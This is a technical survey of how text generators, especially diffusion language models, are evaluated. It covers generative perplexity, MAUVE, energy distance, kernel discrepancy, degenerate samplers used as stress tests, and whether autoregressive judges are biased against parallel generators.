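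Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the text doesn't have to make sense. The evidence is clearest in small models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that larger models use a more complex mechanism that follows the same principle. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) tests for induction heads on text nearly identical to the Periodic sampler's. It gives models, including the smallest GPT-2, the 100 most common English tokens in shuffled order, twice.

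*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that models give a sentence a higher probability each time it recurs, especially if it was probable to begin with. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces this to repetition in the training text, and reports that a model trained to rely less on repeated words no longer fell into endless loops. But names and phrases recur in real documents too, and copying them helps a model predict the text, so a more accurate judge would probably still give repeated nonsense a low perplexity.

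### Comparing whole collections

Several measures compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. To compute MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues introduced, a language model (usually GPT-2 Large) reads every text, and a program stores the model's internal activations at the last token. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the texts into groups with similar activations. Let *P* be the shares of the human texts in each group and *Q* the shares of the generated texts. The program compares both with mixtures of the two, *R<sub>λ</sub>* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, and plots the points

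$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right)$$

for every *λ* between 0 and 1, with *c* usually set to 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 if the shares are identical and approaches 0 if the collections have no groups in common. The divergence of *Q* penalises text unlike anything people write, and the divergence of *P* penalises a generator for leaving out kinds of text that people do write. The generator that imitated human perplexity scored 0.06 on MAUVE, compared with 0.94 for GPT-2's best-rated output.

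MAUVE is weaker at detecting small faults. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from a set of human texts. These texts still scored closer to human writing on MAUVE than GPT-2's output did, and deleting the articles affected the score less than cutting texts to a third of their length. Perplexity is better at detecting local damage such as a replaced span of tokens. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of each 128-token text with tokens from another text, perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, while MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.958.

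Energy distance compares distances between texts. If *X* and *X′* are human texts and *Y* and *Y′* are generated ones, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

A generator that repeats one text makes the last term zero, which increases the distance. Franca and Tong describe each text by handcrafted features of its entities and discourse, without using a language model, so the measure can detect only differences in those features.

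They also introduce the Jeffreys coding divergence, a measure based on data compression. One compression program learns from 512 human texts and another from 512 generated ones, and both then encode held-out texts of each kind. The extra bits per byte that the program trained on generated text uses for human text measure how much of human writing the generator fails to cover. The extra bits that the program trained on human text uses for generated text measure how unlike human writing the output is. The divergence is the average of the two.

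The separate figures can be more informative than their average. The diffusion model ELF-M had an excess of 0.050 bits per byte on its own output but 0.181 on human text, which suggests that its writing is realistic but limited. Plaid's figures were nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.085.

The table shows results of the nonsense test on OpenWebText for these measures and three others. Gradient moment compares how the two collections would change GPT-2's parameters in training. Fréchet distance compares the means and spreads of GPT-2 Large's activations, and character discrepancy compares the frequencies of sequences of three to five characters. Lower is better for every measure except MAUVE.

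| Measure | Trained models, best to worst | Top-64 | Mirror | Periodic | Phrase bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.925 to 0.307 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Energy distance | 0.21 to 2.47 | 84.3 | 11.2 | 28.6 | 8.7 |
| Gradient moment | 1.7 to 31.4 | 286.8 | 72.9 | 54.5 | 116.1 |
| Coding divergence | 0.080 to 0.456 | 4.783 | 0.479 | 3.972 | 0.884 |
| Fréchet distance | 369 to 716 | 1,106 | 708 | 2,228 | 624 |
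| Character discrepancy | 0.033 to 0.341 | 0.588 | 0.214 | 0.841 | 0.473 |

MAUVE, energy distance and gradient moment pass clearly, and the coding divergence passes narrowly. Franca and Tong describe all four samplers as substantially worse than every trained model on the coding divergence, but Mirror's score is only 5% above the worst trained model's. The compression program uses at most two and a half bytes of context, so it can't detect that the second half of a text copies the first.

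Fréchet distance and character discrepancy fail this check. Fréchet distance ranks Mirror and the phrase bank above one trained model. Character discrepancy ranks Mirror above two trained models on OpenWebText and above seven of the nine trained configurations on LM1B. Mirror uses common words in roughly the right proportions, and a count of short character sequences mostly measures that.

Formatting may also affect the results on LM1B. In the published examples, the human text is in lower case with markers between sentences, while the samplers' text has capitals and no markers. LangFlow's examples also lack the markers, and its MAUVE score was 0.009, hardly above the samplers' 0.004, although its texts are recognisable English.

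### Measuring variety without human text

Self-BLEU and position-wise entropy compare generated texts only with one another. Both detect the Periodic sampler, whose self-BLEU is 1.000, the maximum, and whose position-wise entropy is zero. Neither detects Mirror. Its texts differ from one another, so its self-BLEU is 0.053, compared with 0.050 for human text. Its position-wise entropy is the same as if every token were independent, because copying doesn't change how often each token appears at a given position. Mirror scored better than every trained model on the corrected perplexity that uses this entropy.

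Position-wise entropy would also fail to detect the Periodic sampler if each text started at a random point in the 400-token list. Every position could then hold any of the 400 tokens, so the entropy at each position would be ln 400, or 5.99 nats, even though the sampler could write only 400 different texts. Self-BLEU would still reveal the overlap between texts. A researcher can detect Mirror by counting repeated four-token sequences within each text.

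### How the rankings changed

Franca and Tong scored 1,024 texts from each trained model. The last column averages a model's ranks on the six measures in the previous table, with the four samplers included in the ranking:

| Generator | Perplexity | MAUVE | Energy distance | Coding divergence | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 2.393 | 0.456 | 12.00 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.433 | 0.080 | 4.00 |
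| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.115 | 5.67 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.411 | 0.113 | 2.58 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 0.213 | 0.179 | 5.17 |
| FMLM | 45.1 | 0.343 | 2.473 | 0.260 | 11.50 |
| SDTT teacher | 54.4 | 0.587 | 1.358 | 0.159 | 8.33 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 0.396 | 1.735 | 0.209 | 10.17 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 0.871 | 0.393 | 0.136 | 2.83 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 0.609 | 0.790 | 0.140 | 6.00 |
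| SEDD | 110.0 | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.119 | 5.33 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.827 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 5.08 |

CoBit-M has the lowest perplexity of the trained models and the worst mean rank. RePlaid is ninth by perplexity but second by mean rank. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between perplexity and mean rank is -0.13, so perplexity barely predicts agreement with human text as these measures define it.

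The mean rank exaggerates some small differences. Six models have Fréchet distances between 368.8 and 372.2, a range of 1%, yet they fill the top six places on that measure. CoBit-M was clearly the worst trained model on four of the six measures, so its position doesn't depend on such small differences. A randomly selected example suggests why it did badly, as its opening contains the same block of news headlines twice, including one about a Vietnamese airline. Part of that headline also appears in the phrase bank's output, so the block is probably boilerplate that occurs on many pages of OpenWebText.

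When given more steps to generate text, both CoBit-M and a model called ELF-B reached lower perplexity than human text, but their energy distance from human text grew. Growing overlap between texts explains this result for CoBit-M, while individual ELF-B texts became more repetitive.

### Changing the encoder

MAUVE, Fréchet distance and gradient moment use GPT-2's activations or gradients instead of its probabilities, but its training text and biases can still affect the result. Franca and Tong tested how much the choice of model matters by computing four kinds of distance, including MAUVE, with five encoders (the models that turn each text into numbers). With the encoder fixed, the four distances ranked the 16 generators almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00, but changing the encoder moved ELF-M from second place to ninth.

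Pillutla and colleagues had found much less sensitivity to the encoder. When they replaced GPT-2 Large with RoBERTa as the encoder, the old and new MAUVE scores had a rank correlation of 0.993. Their generators were mostly GPT-2 models of different sizes with different sampling methods, some of them obviously bad. Different kinds of diffusion model are probably harder to rank consistently because they fail in different ways, and each encoder may respond to some of those failures more than to others.

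MAUVE scores also depend on the settings and the number of texts. Jiang and colleagues repeated 64 human texts eight times to make a collection of 512, which scored 0.68 with 16 groups and 0.02 with 64. In Franca and Tong's benchmark, every generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the number of texts increased. MAUVE scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the encoder, the number of groups and the number of texts all match.

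Franca and Tong recommend reporting several measures with different foundations, namely MAUVE, gradient moment, energy distance and the coding divergence. They also include unigram entropy, position-wise entropy and ratings from a prompted judge.

### The Open CDLM protocol

Jiang and colleagues propose a different main measure for their benchmark, Open CDLM. Their Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) represents each text by GPT-2 Large's activations at all of its tokens, with extra weight on the last one. A function *k* then gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1, and

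$$\text{KTD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y)$$

This works like energy distance, with similarities in place of distances. The table combines their results for trained models with those for collections that they damaged on purpose, in order of KTD:

| Collection | Perplexity | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.91 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.36 | 0.932 | 0.017 |
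| RePlaid (their own training run) | 22.47 | 0.620 | 0.026 |
| LangFlow | 36.16 | 0.900 | 0.027 |
| *Damaged:* repetitive texts mixed with joined fragments | 11.37 | 0.639 | 0.029 |
| *Damaged:* unrelated fragments with low perplexity, joined | 11.42 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Duo | 77.18 | 0.855 | 0.056 |
| MDLM | 42.25 | 0.640 | 0.073 |
| ELF | 7.30 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| FLM | 61.58 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| *Damaged:* each text starts again halfway | 4.62 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
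| *Damaged:* one article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| *Damaged:* one text copied throughout | 6.43 | 0.004 | 1.020 |

As in the other benchmark, the trained model with the lowest perplexity does badly on the other measures. ELF's MAUVE score is about as low as that of a single copied text. This run used 1,024 steps, while the ELF-M that scored 0.862 in the other benchmark used 64. The difference fits the finding that extra steps can make these models worse.

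KTD detects copying very clearly, but it rates two of the damaged collections as closer to human text than Duo or MDLM. This ranking may be right, because people wrote every fragment and the models' own sentences often make little sense. Even so, a KTD within the range of trained models does not guarantee coherent documents. Jiang and colleagues did not run KTD on the four samplers, so it remains untested on them.

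They recommend fixing the human reference texts, the number and length of outputs, the encoder and the similarity function before comparing any models. The similarity function should be scaled using a separate set of human texts. Scoring a second set of human texts against the reference, as if a generator had produced them, shows how much the score varies by chance. Differences between models should be reported with uncertainty estimates from independent runs.

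The protocol also requires separate counts of exact duplicates, near-duplicates, repeated four-token sequences and invalid outputs. Researchers should keep duplicates and invalid outputs in the collection, because removing them would make the generator look better than it is.

Rare failures need to be counted separately because they barely change an overall score. If a share *ε* of the texts comes from a faulty source and the rest match human writing perfectly, the KTD is at most 2*ε*<sup>2</sup>. A generator that wrote nonsense 1% of the time and otherwise matched human writing would have a KTD of at most 0.0002, far below the 0.017 of the best trained model. A fault that affects one text in a thousand would not appear in about 60% of samples of 512 texts.

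## Separating the judge's effect from the text's fluency

GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, but many of the generators it scores produce text in other ways. Ruffenach argues that this makes the comparison unfair, because an autoregressive judge favours text from autoregressive generators regardless of its quality. Replacing GPT-2 with a newer autoregressive judge would not remove such a bias.

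### The case for a structural bias

Ruffenach's argument comes from experiments with a generator called a GP-VAE. The GP-VAE first draws a sequence of hidden vectors, one per token, from a Gaussian process, which makes each vector depend on the ones before it. A decoder then converts all the vectors into tokens in parallel, so the tokens depend on one another only through the hidden vectors.

Ruffenach compared this model with a version whose hidden vectors are independent, and with a small autoregressive Transformer. The training text was Wikipedia articles in blocks of 64 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 then scored continuations of 64 tokens:

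| Generator | GPT-2 perplexity | Rare-token fraction | Repeated token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-VAE, sequential hidden vectors | 162,608 | 0.859 | 0% |
| GP-VAE, independent hidden vectors | 284,634 | 0.938 | 0% |
| Autoregressive Transformer | 109 | 0.109 | 25% |

The rare-token fractions equal 55/64, 60/64 and 7/64, so each row probably describes a single continuation.

According to Ruffenach, GPT-2 has learned how each token depends on the previous ones, and text from an autoregressive model has the same kind of structure, so text organised by hidden vectors could get a low probability even if it is coherent. Two other results seem to support this. When each model scored held-out text itself, the GP-VAE had a much lower perplexity than the Transformer (3.17 compared with 14.12). And in an experiment on the smaller WikiText-2 collection, the Transformer's output fell into short loops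 within 32 tokens, yet GPT-2 gave these loops very low perplexity. Ruffenach concludes that GPT-2's scores measure closeness to the autoregressive family, and uses them mainly to compare the two versions of the GP-VAE.

The loops are good evidence that low perplexity doesn't imply quality, but they don't show which generators the judge favours, because the Periodic sampler also gets a low perplexity by repeating text and it contains no language model.

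### Any distribution over texts has a left-to-right form

The judge receives only the finished tokens, not the order in which the generator produced them. If a Transformer and a GP-VAE produced the same sentence, both copies would get the same score. Any bias against parallel generators would therefore have to come from features of the text they write.

Autoregressive judges can in principle represent the distribution of text from any generator, because the chain rule applies to every probability distribution. Suppose a generator flips a hidden coin and writes "New York" for heads and "Los Angeles" for tails, producing both words at once. A left-to-right model can represent this distribution exactly by giving "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, then giving the matching second word a probability of 1.

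The GP-VAE is a larger case of the same thing. If *z* stands for all its hidden vectors, the probability of the next token given the earlier ones is

$$G(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\, dz$$

The earlier tokens are evidence about the hidden vectors, just as "New" is evidence that the coin landed heads, and the hidden vectors determine what is likely to come next. Calculating the next-token probabilities requires a difficult integral over the hidden vectors, but an autoregressive model with enough capacity and training text could learn them. GPT-2 therefore doesn't have to give the GP-VAE's text a low probability just because it predicts from left to right.

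A researcher could check this by training a small left-to-right model on a large sample of the generator's output and testing it on the rest. A low perplexity would mean the text has regularities that GPT-2 failed to predict. The text could still be bad, since a model trained on the Periodic sampler's output would soon predict it perfectly.

### Comparing the scores with random tokens

The size of the GP-VAE's perplexities is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose someone picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. Whatever probabilities *p*(*v*) the judge gives at some position, the expected surprisal there is

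$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \ln p(v) \;\ge\; \ln V$$

because the average of several logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of their average, and the average probability is 1/*V*. For GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens, the minimum is 10.8 nats. Random tokens therefore have an expected perplexity of at least 50,257, and they reach that minimum only if the judge considers all tokens equally likely. GPT-2 makes much more confident predictions than that, so its perplexity for random tokens is higher.

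The rare-token fraction has a similar minimum. At most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 10<sup>-4</sup> or more, because the probabilities add up to 1. At least 40,257 of GPT-2's tokens are therefore rare in any context, so the expected rare-token fraction of random text is at least 0.80.

Both versions of the GP-VAE score above both minimums. Their scores provide no evidence that the continuations were any better than random tokens, and it is hard to see how coherent English could score this badly when ordinary web pages have a perplexity of about 17 under GPT-2 Large. Scoring a few pages of random tokens with GPT-2 would take seconds and would show what noise scores.

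Generating tokens in parallel doesn't by itself lead to scores this high. Amin and colleagues ran DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model distilled to write in few steps, with a single step, so it drew almost all of its 1,024 tokens independently. The resulting texts had a perplexity of 3,371 under GPT-2 Large, 48 times lower than the GP-VAE's better score. These texts were longer and were scored by a larger GPT-2, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

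The GP-VAE did better on WikiText-2. With sequential vectors, its perplexities ranged from 3,790 for 32-token continuations to 25,500 for 512-token ones. These scores are below the minimum for random tokens, so the output had some structure that GPT-2 could predict. But a third of the tokens in the shortest continuations were rare.

### Why the GP-VAE's own perplexity is so low

When the GP-VAE scores a held-out text, its encoder turns the text into hidden vectors, and its decoder predicts the tokens from those vectors. Its perplexity therefore measures how well it can recover a text from a detailed summary of that text, while the Transformer predicts each token from the earlier ones alone. For this reason, Ruffenach warns against comparing the two models' perplexities on validation text. The comparison of 3.17 with 14.12 is meant to be fairer, but the GP-VAE's figure still depends on the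 hidden vectors.

A valid comparison would count the information in those vectors. The training objective measures this information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the Gaussian process. On WikiText-2, the measured value stayed at an imposed cap of 8 nats per token, so the true value was at least that. Specifying a token outright takes at most 10.8 nats, so the hidden vectors could contain most of the information needed to identify each token.

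The decoder's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 2.25, which adds 0.8 nats. Together these give an upper bound on the average surprisal of at least 8.8 nats, or a perplexity of about 6,700. The Transformer's exact perplexity was about 24. An upper bound can't prove that the GP-VAE predicts badly, but the GP-VAE no longer appears to have an advantage over the Transformer.

The measure also gives a better score to the GP-VAE that Ruffenach considers less coherent. On held-out continuations from WikiText-103, that version, which has independent vectors, had a perplexity of 2.35, compared with 3.17 for the other (lower is better).

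GPT-2 also doesn't always assign parallel generators higher perplexity than autoregressive ones. Three of the diffusion models in Franca and Tong's benchmark had lower perplexity than its autoregressive baseline. The GP-VAE results are therefore weak evidence of a structural bias, and a simpler explanation is that the output was bad.

### How a trained judge can still favour some generators

The chain rule shows what a perfect judge could do. A real judge has a limited size and was trained on one collection of text, so it may predict some texts worse than others that are equally good.

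The clearest examples involve judges scoring their own output. Kornhardt and colleagues report that when GPT-2 Large is the judge, its own text scores better than text from the more powerful GPT-2 XL. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found the same pattern with GPT-2 small and medium, which both ranked their own text above that of larger models. OPT-2.7b ranked the larger models' text higher, as most researchers would expect. Scores based on BART and T5 also strongly favoured generators built on the same model as the judge.

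This follows partly from the formula for generative perplexity, which adds the generator's entropy to its divergence from the judge. A judge has no divergence from itself, so its own text scores badly only if that text is very varied. But GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL both write from left to right, so sharing parameters with the judge can explain why one scores better, while the direction of writing can't. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* advises against using a judge that is also one of the generators, or the basis for one.

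A judge could also penalise parallel generators too heavily. Suppose both kinds of generator write a wrong word early in a sentence. An autoregressive generator has that word in its context and often continues with words that fit it, so the judge can predict them fairly well. A parallel generator may have chosen the next words without conditioning on the wrong one, so they can have high surprisal too. Readers might also find the parallel generator's sentence worse, in which case its higher score is correct. The score would be biased only if it rose by more than the readers' ratings fell, which perplexity alone can't show.

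### Judges that do not predict from left to right

If the direction of prediction matters, a judge that works in another direction should give different results. In theory, reversing the direction changes how the surprisal is divided among the tokens, but not the total. Here is an invented example with the phrase "New York":

| Direction | First prediction | Second prediction | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
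| Left to right | "New": 0.01 | "York" after "New": 0.1 | 6.9 nats |
| Right to left | "York": 0.002 | "New" before "York": 0.5 | 6.9 nats |

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that reversing all text would leave the best achievable perplexity unchanged, even though sentences do not read the same backwards.

Trained models only come close to this. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, compared models that predict the next token with models that predict the previous one. They found a small difference in average surprisal that was consistent across languages, model sizes and training times. They attribute the difference to computational difficulty and the sparsity of the relationships to be learned. For example, if a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a left-to-right model can predict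 the product by multiplying, but a right-to-left model would have to factor the product to predict the primes.

So the direction can affect a trained model's predictions. But the effect on how well models learn natural language is subtle, much smaller than the factor of about 1,500 between the Transformer and the GP-VAE. A more direct test would be to train a left-to-right judge and a right-to-left judge on the same text, then have each score the output of both kinds of generator.

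Diffusion language models can also be judges. In *DiffScore*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They hide a random share of a text's tokens, have the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides, and average the log probabilities. They argue that left-to-right scoring has a positional bias because the first tokens have little context.

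In a test on machine translations into English, scores from LLaDA had an average rank correlation of 0.345 with human ratings, compared with 0.312 for GPT-2 Large. After further training, LLaDA reached 0.356, while an autoregressive method based on BART reached 0.342. The differences are small, and LLaDA has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large. The improvement could come from its size, its training text, or its use of context on both sides.

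*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used judges of more similar size, comparing the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with an autoregressive Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters. The texts were news summaries that people had rated on several qualities. The diffusion scores helped most with relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the important information. A prompted Qwen model's relevance ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.307. Adding Qwen's log probabilities raised the correlation to 0.327, and adding LLaDA's scores as well raised it to 0.364.

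The diffusion scores added little for fluency and almost nothing for coherence, where autoregressive log probability remained the strongest signal. If autoregressive judges had a large bias in scoring fluency, the diffusion scores should have added more by correcting it. However, the experiment did not compare autoregressive writers with parallel ones, so it could have missed a bias that appears only in that comparison.

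### A crossed design

A fair test needs several judges to score the same texts from several generators. The researcher saves each generator's output as plain text, so that every judge receives identical characters, and splits it into tokens with each judge's own tokeniser. All judges should score the same span of each text and reset their context at the same document boundaries. Dividing the total surprisal of each span by its length in bytes then removes most of the effect of different vocabularies.

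The average score for generator *g* under judge *j* has four parts:

$$s_{gj} = \mu + a_g + b_j + c_{gj}$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean. The generator effect, *a<sub>g</sub>*, is how far the generator's texts score from that mean, averaged across judges. The judge effect, *b<sub>j</sub>*, is how high or low the judge scores everything. The interaction, *c<sub>gj</sub>*, is the part of the score specific to this pair of judge and generator.

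In this invented example, the scores are in bits per byte:

| Generator | Left-to-right judge | Masked judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The generator effects are -0.10 for the autoregressive model and +0.10 for the diffusion model. The judge effects are +0.15 for the left-to-right judge and -0.15 for the masked judge, which means only that all of these texts are easier for the masked judge to predict. Without an interaction, the diffusion model's score under the left-to-right judge would be 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.25. The actual score is 1.30, so the interaction is 0.05.

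Comparing the gaps between generators is often easier. The diffusion model's score is 0.30 higher under the left-to-right judge and 0.10 higher under the masked judge. Its text is therefore less predictable under both judges, but the size of the gap differs. This difference doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the left-to-right judge could be exaggerating the gap or the masked judge could be missing real faults.

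(A masked judge's score may be only a bound or an estimate of a text's surprisal. It can still take part in a crossed design if its error is about the same for every generator, which is another assumption to check.)

The choice of judges determines what an interaction can show. GPT-2 and a recent Qwen model differ in size, age, training text and vocabulary, so any of these could explain a disagreement. To isolate the effect of prediction direction, a researcher would train two copies of one network on the same documents, one with the token order reversed. The effect of training text could be isolated by keeping the direction the same and training the copies on different collections of documents.

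The design should also include human writing and random tokens. Human writing shows how far each generator's output is from ordinary text under each judge, and random tokens would have immediately exposed the problem with the GP-VAE's scores. Uncertainty estimates should come from resampling whole texts, since tokens within a text are not independent.

### Re-scoring with Qwen2.5 judges

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*, checked their GPT-2 Large results with two Qwen2.5 judges. Their generator, PSF, uses a diffusion-like process to plan a document. It then writes several blocks in parallel, working from left to right within each block. They compared it with diffusion models and with an autoregressive model that they trained on the same collection. These are some of the perplexities, with the generators' unigram entropy at or close to 5.16:

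| Text | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Autoregressive model, same training text | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Large PSF, 8 blocks | 16.0 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| PSF, 8 blocks | 22.8 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| ELF-B | 24.0 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| PSF, 64 blocks | 39.2 | 35.0 | 32.3 |
| BD3-LM | 42.1 | 33 | 31 |
| Human text (entropy about 5.4) | 16.9 | 14.0 | 10.8 |

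The generators rank in broadly the same order under all three judges, but some close comparisons depend on the judge. PSF with 64 blocks scores better than BD3-LM (a diffusion model that writes one short block after another) under GPT-2 Large but worse under both Qwen judges. A researcher who used only GPT-2 Large could have reported PSF's lead without knowing that it reverses under the Qwen judges.

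The autoregressive model and the large PSF tie under GPT-2 Large, but under the bigger Qwen judge, the large PSF's perplexity is 12% lower than the autoregressive model's. All three judges are autoregressive, so a general bias toward autoregressive generators can't explain this change. The cause must be something that differs between the judges, perhaps their training text. PSF is also partly autoregressive, so it is a less strict test of that bias than a generator that writes every token in parallel.

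The judges' scores differ most on human text. GPT-2 Large assigns GPT-2 small's text a lower perplexity than human text (13.2 compared with 16.9), while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge assigns it a higher one (13.2 compared with 10.8). The gap in log perplexity between the two kinds of text changes by 0.45 nats per token from one judge to the other.

The texts from GPT-2 small differed slightly between the two comparisons, because the score under GPT-2 Large is interpolated at an entropy of 5.16 and the Qwen score comes from texts with an entropy of 5.19. This probably matters little, since GPT-2 small's perplexity under GPT-2 Large rises from 13.2 to 16.3 between entropies of 5.16 and 5.25. At that rate, a difference of 0.03 in entropy would account for only about 0.07 of the 0.45 nats.

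The reversal has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large were trained on the same text, which could make their predictions unusually similar. Some of the human documents may have been in Qwen's training text, since they come from public web pages. Or a stronger judge may be better at using the long-range structure of human writing, which GPT-2 small's text lacks. Scoring human documents written after Qwen2.5's release would test the second explanation.

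### GPT-2 Large and Qwen3 on the same outputs

Amin and colleagues had two judges, GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base, score the same 800 saved outputs. Half came from MDLM and half from DiDi-Instruct, generated with several step counts and two sampling settings. Across the 16 combinations with at least 16 steps, the two judges' perplexities had a rank correlation of 0.98.

A high correlation is expected here, because GPT-2 Large's perplexities for those 16 combinations ranged from 15 to 344, and almost any two competent judges would rank such different combinations in nearly the same order. The range came mostly from the number of steps and the sampling settings, so comparing the two generators at the same settings is more informative. The table shows MDLM's perplexity divided by DiDi-Instruct's, so a value above 1 favours DiDi-Instruct. The sharpened settings are a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit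 sampling.

| Steps | Standard settings: GPT-2 Large | Standard settings: Qwen3 | Sharpened settings: GPT-2 Large | Sharpened settings: Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.58 | 4.69 | 2.33 | 2.71 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| 256 | 3.49 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| 1,024 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 1.48 | 1.56 |

Both judges give DiDi-Instruct better scores in all eight comparisons. The gap between the generators is 0.39 to 1.55 nats per token, and it differs by at most 0.15 nats between judges. Judge-specific effects are therefore small here compared with the difference between the generators. DiDi-Instruct also stays ahead in every comparison when measured in bits per byte, or when only the first document in each output is scored.

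The averaging rule mattered more than the choice of judge. The ratios in the table pool the tokens of all outputs. When Amin and colleagues instead gave each output equal weight and scored only its first document, Qwen3 favoured MDLM in three of the eight comparisons. Researchers should therefore fix the averaging rule before adding judges, because a change in the rule could look like a disagreement between judges.

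### Agreement and shared judge bias

Two judges can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. In the invented example, suppose that both judges overestimate the surprisal of the diffusion model's text by 0.10 bits per byte. Without that error, the text's scores would be 1.20 and 0.80, and the masked judge would rate the two generators as equal. The interaction would not change, because subtracting the same amount from both scores leaves the difference between them the same. The whole error would be in the generator effect, where it would look like a real difference in the text.

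Averaging over more judges reduces errors that vary from judge to judge, but not an error they all share.

GPT-2 Large and Qwen3 are both Transformers trained to predict the next token, largely on web text, and both can predict a repeated passage by copying it from the context. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible text, which would lower its perplexity under either judge. Unlike these two judges, a prompted judge gave MDLM's output equal or better group-level ratings for quality. The correlation of 0.98 between the two judges is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on GPT-2 in particular, but much weaker evidence that DiDi-Instruct writes better.

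Researchers can detect a shared bias only with evidence from outside the class of judges that might share it. If they suspect that the direction of prediction causes the bias, a masked or diffusion judge can help, though these models learn from similar web text and may share other biases. Texts with a known fault, such as a second half copied from the first, can reveal a particular weakness. Researchers need human readers to find a bias they don't already suspect.

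### Asking people about texts on which judges disagree

Human ratings are expensive, and most pairs of texts do little to distinguish between judges because all the judges agree on them. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, developed a way to find more informative pairs. They compared nine language models, including simple counts of word pairs, GPT-2, and several models that fill in hidden words, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. When the researchers paired eight-word sentences from Reddit at random, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

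They then searched for controversial pairs, in which one model gives a high probability only to the first sentence and another model gives a high probability only to the second. "High" meant above the model's median for natural sentences, which avoids comparing raw probabilities between models. For each pair, native English speakers chose the sentence that they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. In total, 100 people took part, and ten of them saw each pair. These are some of the models' worst failures, with log probabilities in the middle columns:

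| Sentence | GPT-2 | Other model | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." | -50.7 | -38.5 (ELECTRA) | 10 |
| "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him." | -32.3 | -58.3 (ELECTRA) | 0 |
| "Grow up and quit whining about minor inconveniences." | -35.7 | -82.7 (BERT) | 10 |
| "The extra a is the correct Sanskrit pronunciation." | -51.1 | -51.1 (BERT) | 0 |
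| "You can reach his stories on an instant." | -64.9 | -60.0 (RoBERTa) | 10 |
| "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope." | -40.5 | -90.9 (RoBERTa) | 0 |

GPT-2 is wrong about the first and third pairs, and BERT is wrong about the second, where it scores the sentence that nobody chose about 32 nats higher. (Vernon Roche is a video game character whose name most of the participants probably didn't know.) The last pair is more serious for anyone who uses GPT-2 to measure fluency. GPT-2 gives an obviously ungrammatical sentence a log probability 24 nats higher than a slightly odd one, while RoBERTa strongly prefers the better sentence.

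The last pair is synthetic. To make such sentences, the researchers started with a natural sentence and replaced words one at a time, lowering its probability under one model without lowering it under the other. Lowering the probability under GPT-2 while keeping it at least as high under ELECTRA turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Reversing the models' roles turned the same sentence into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

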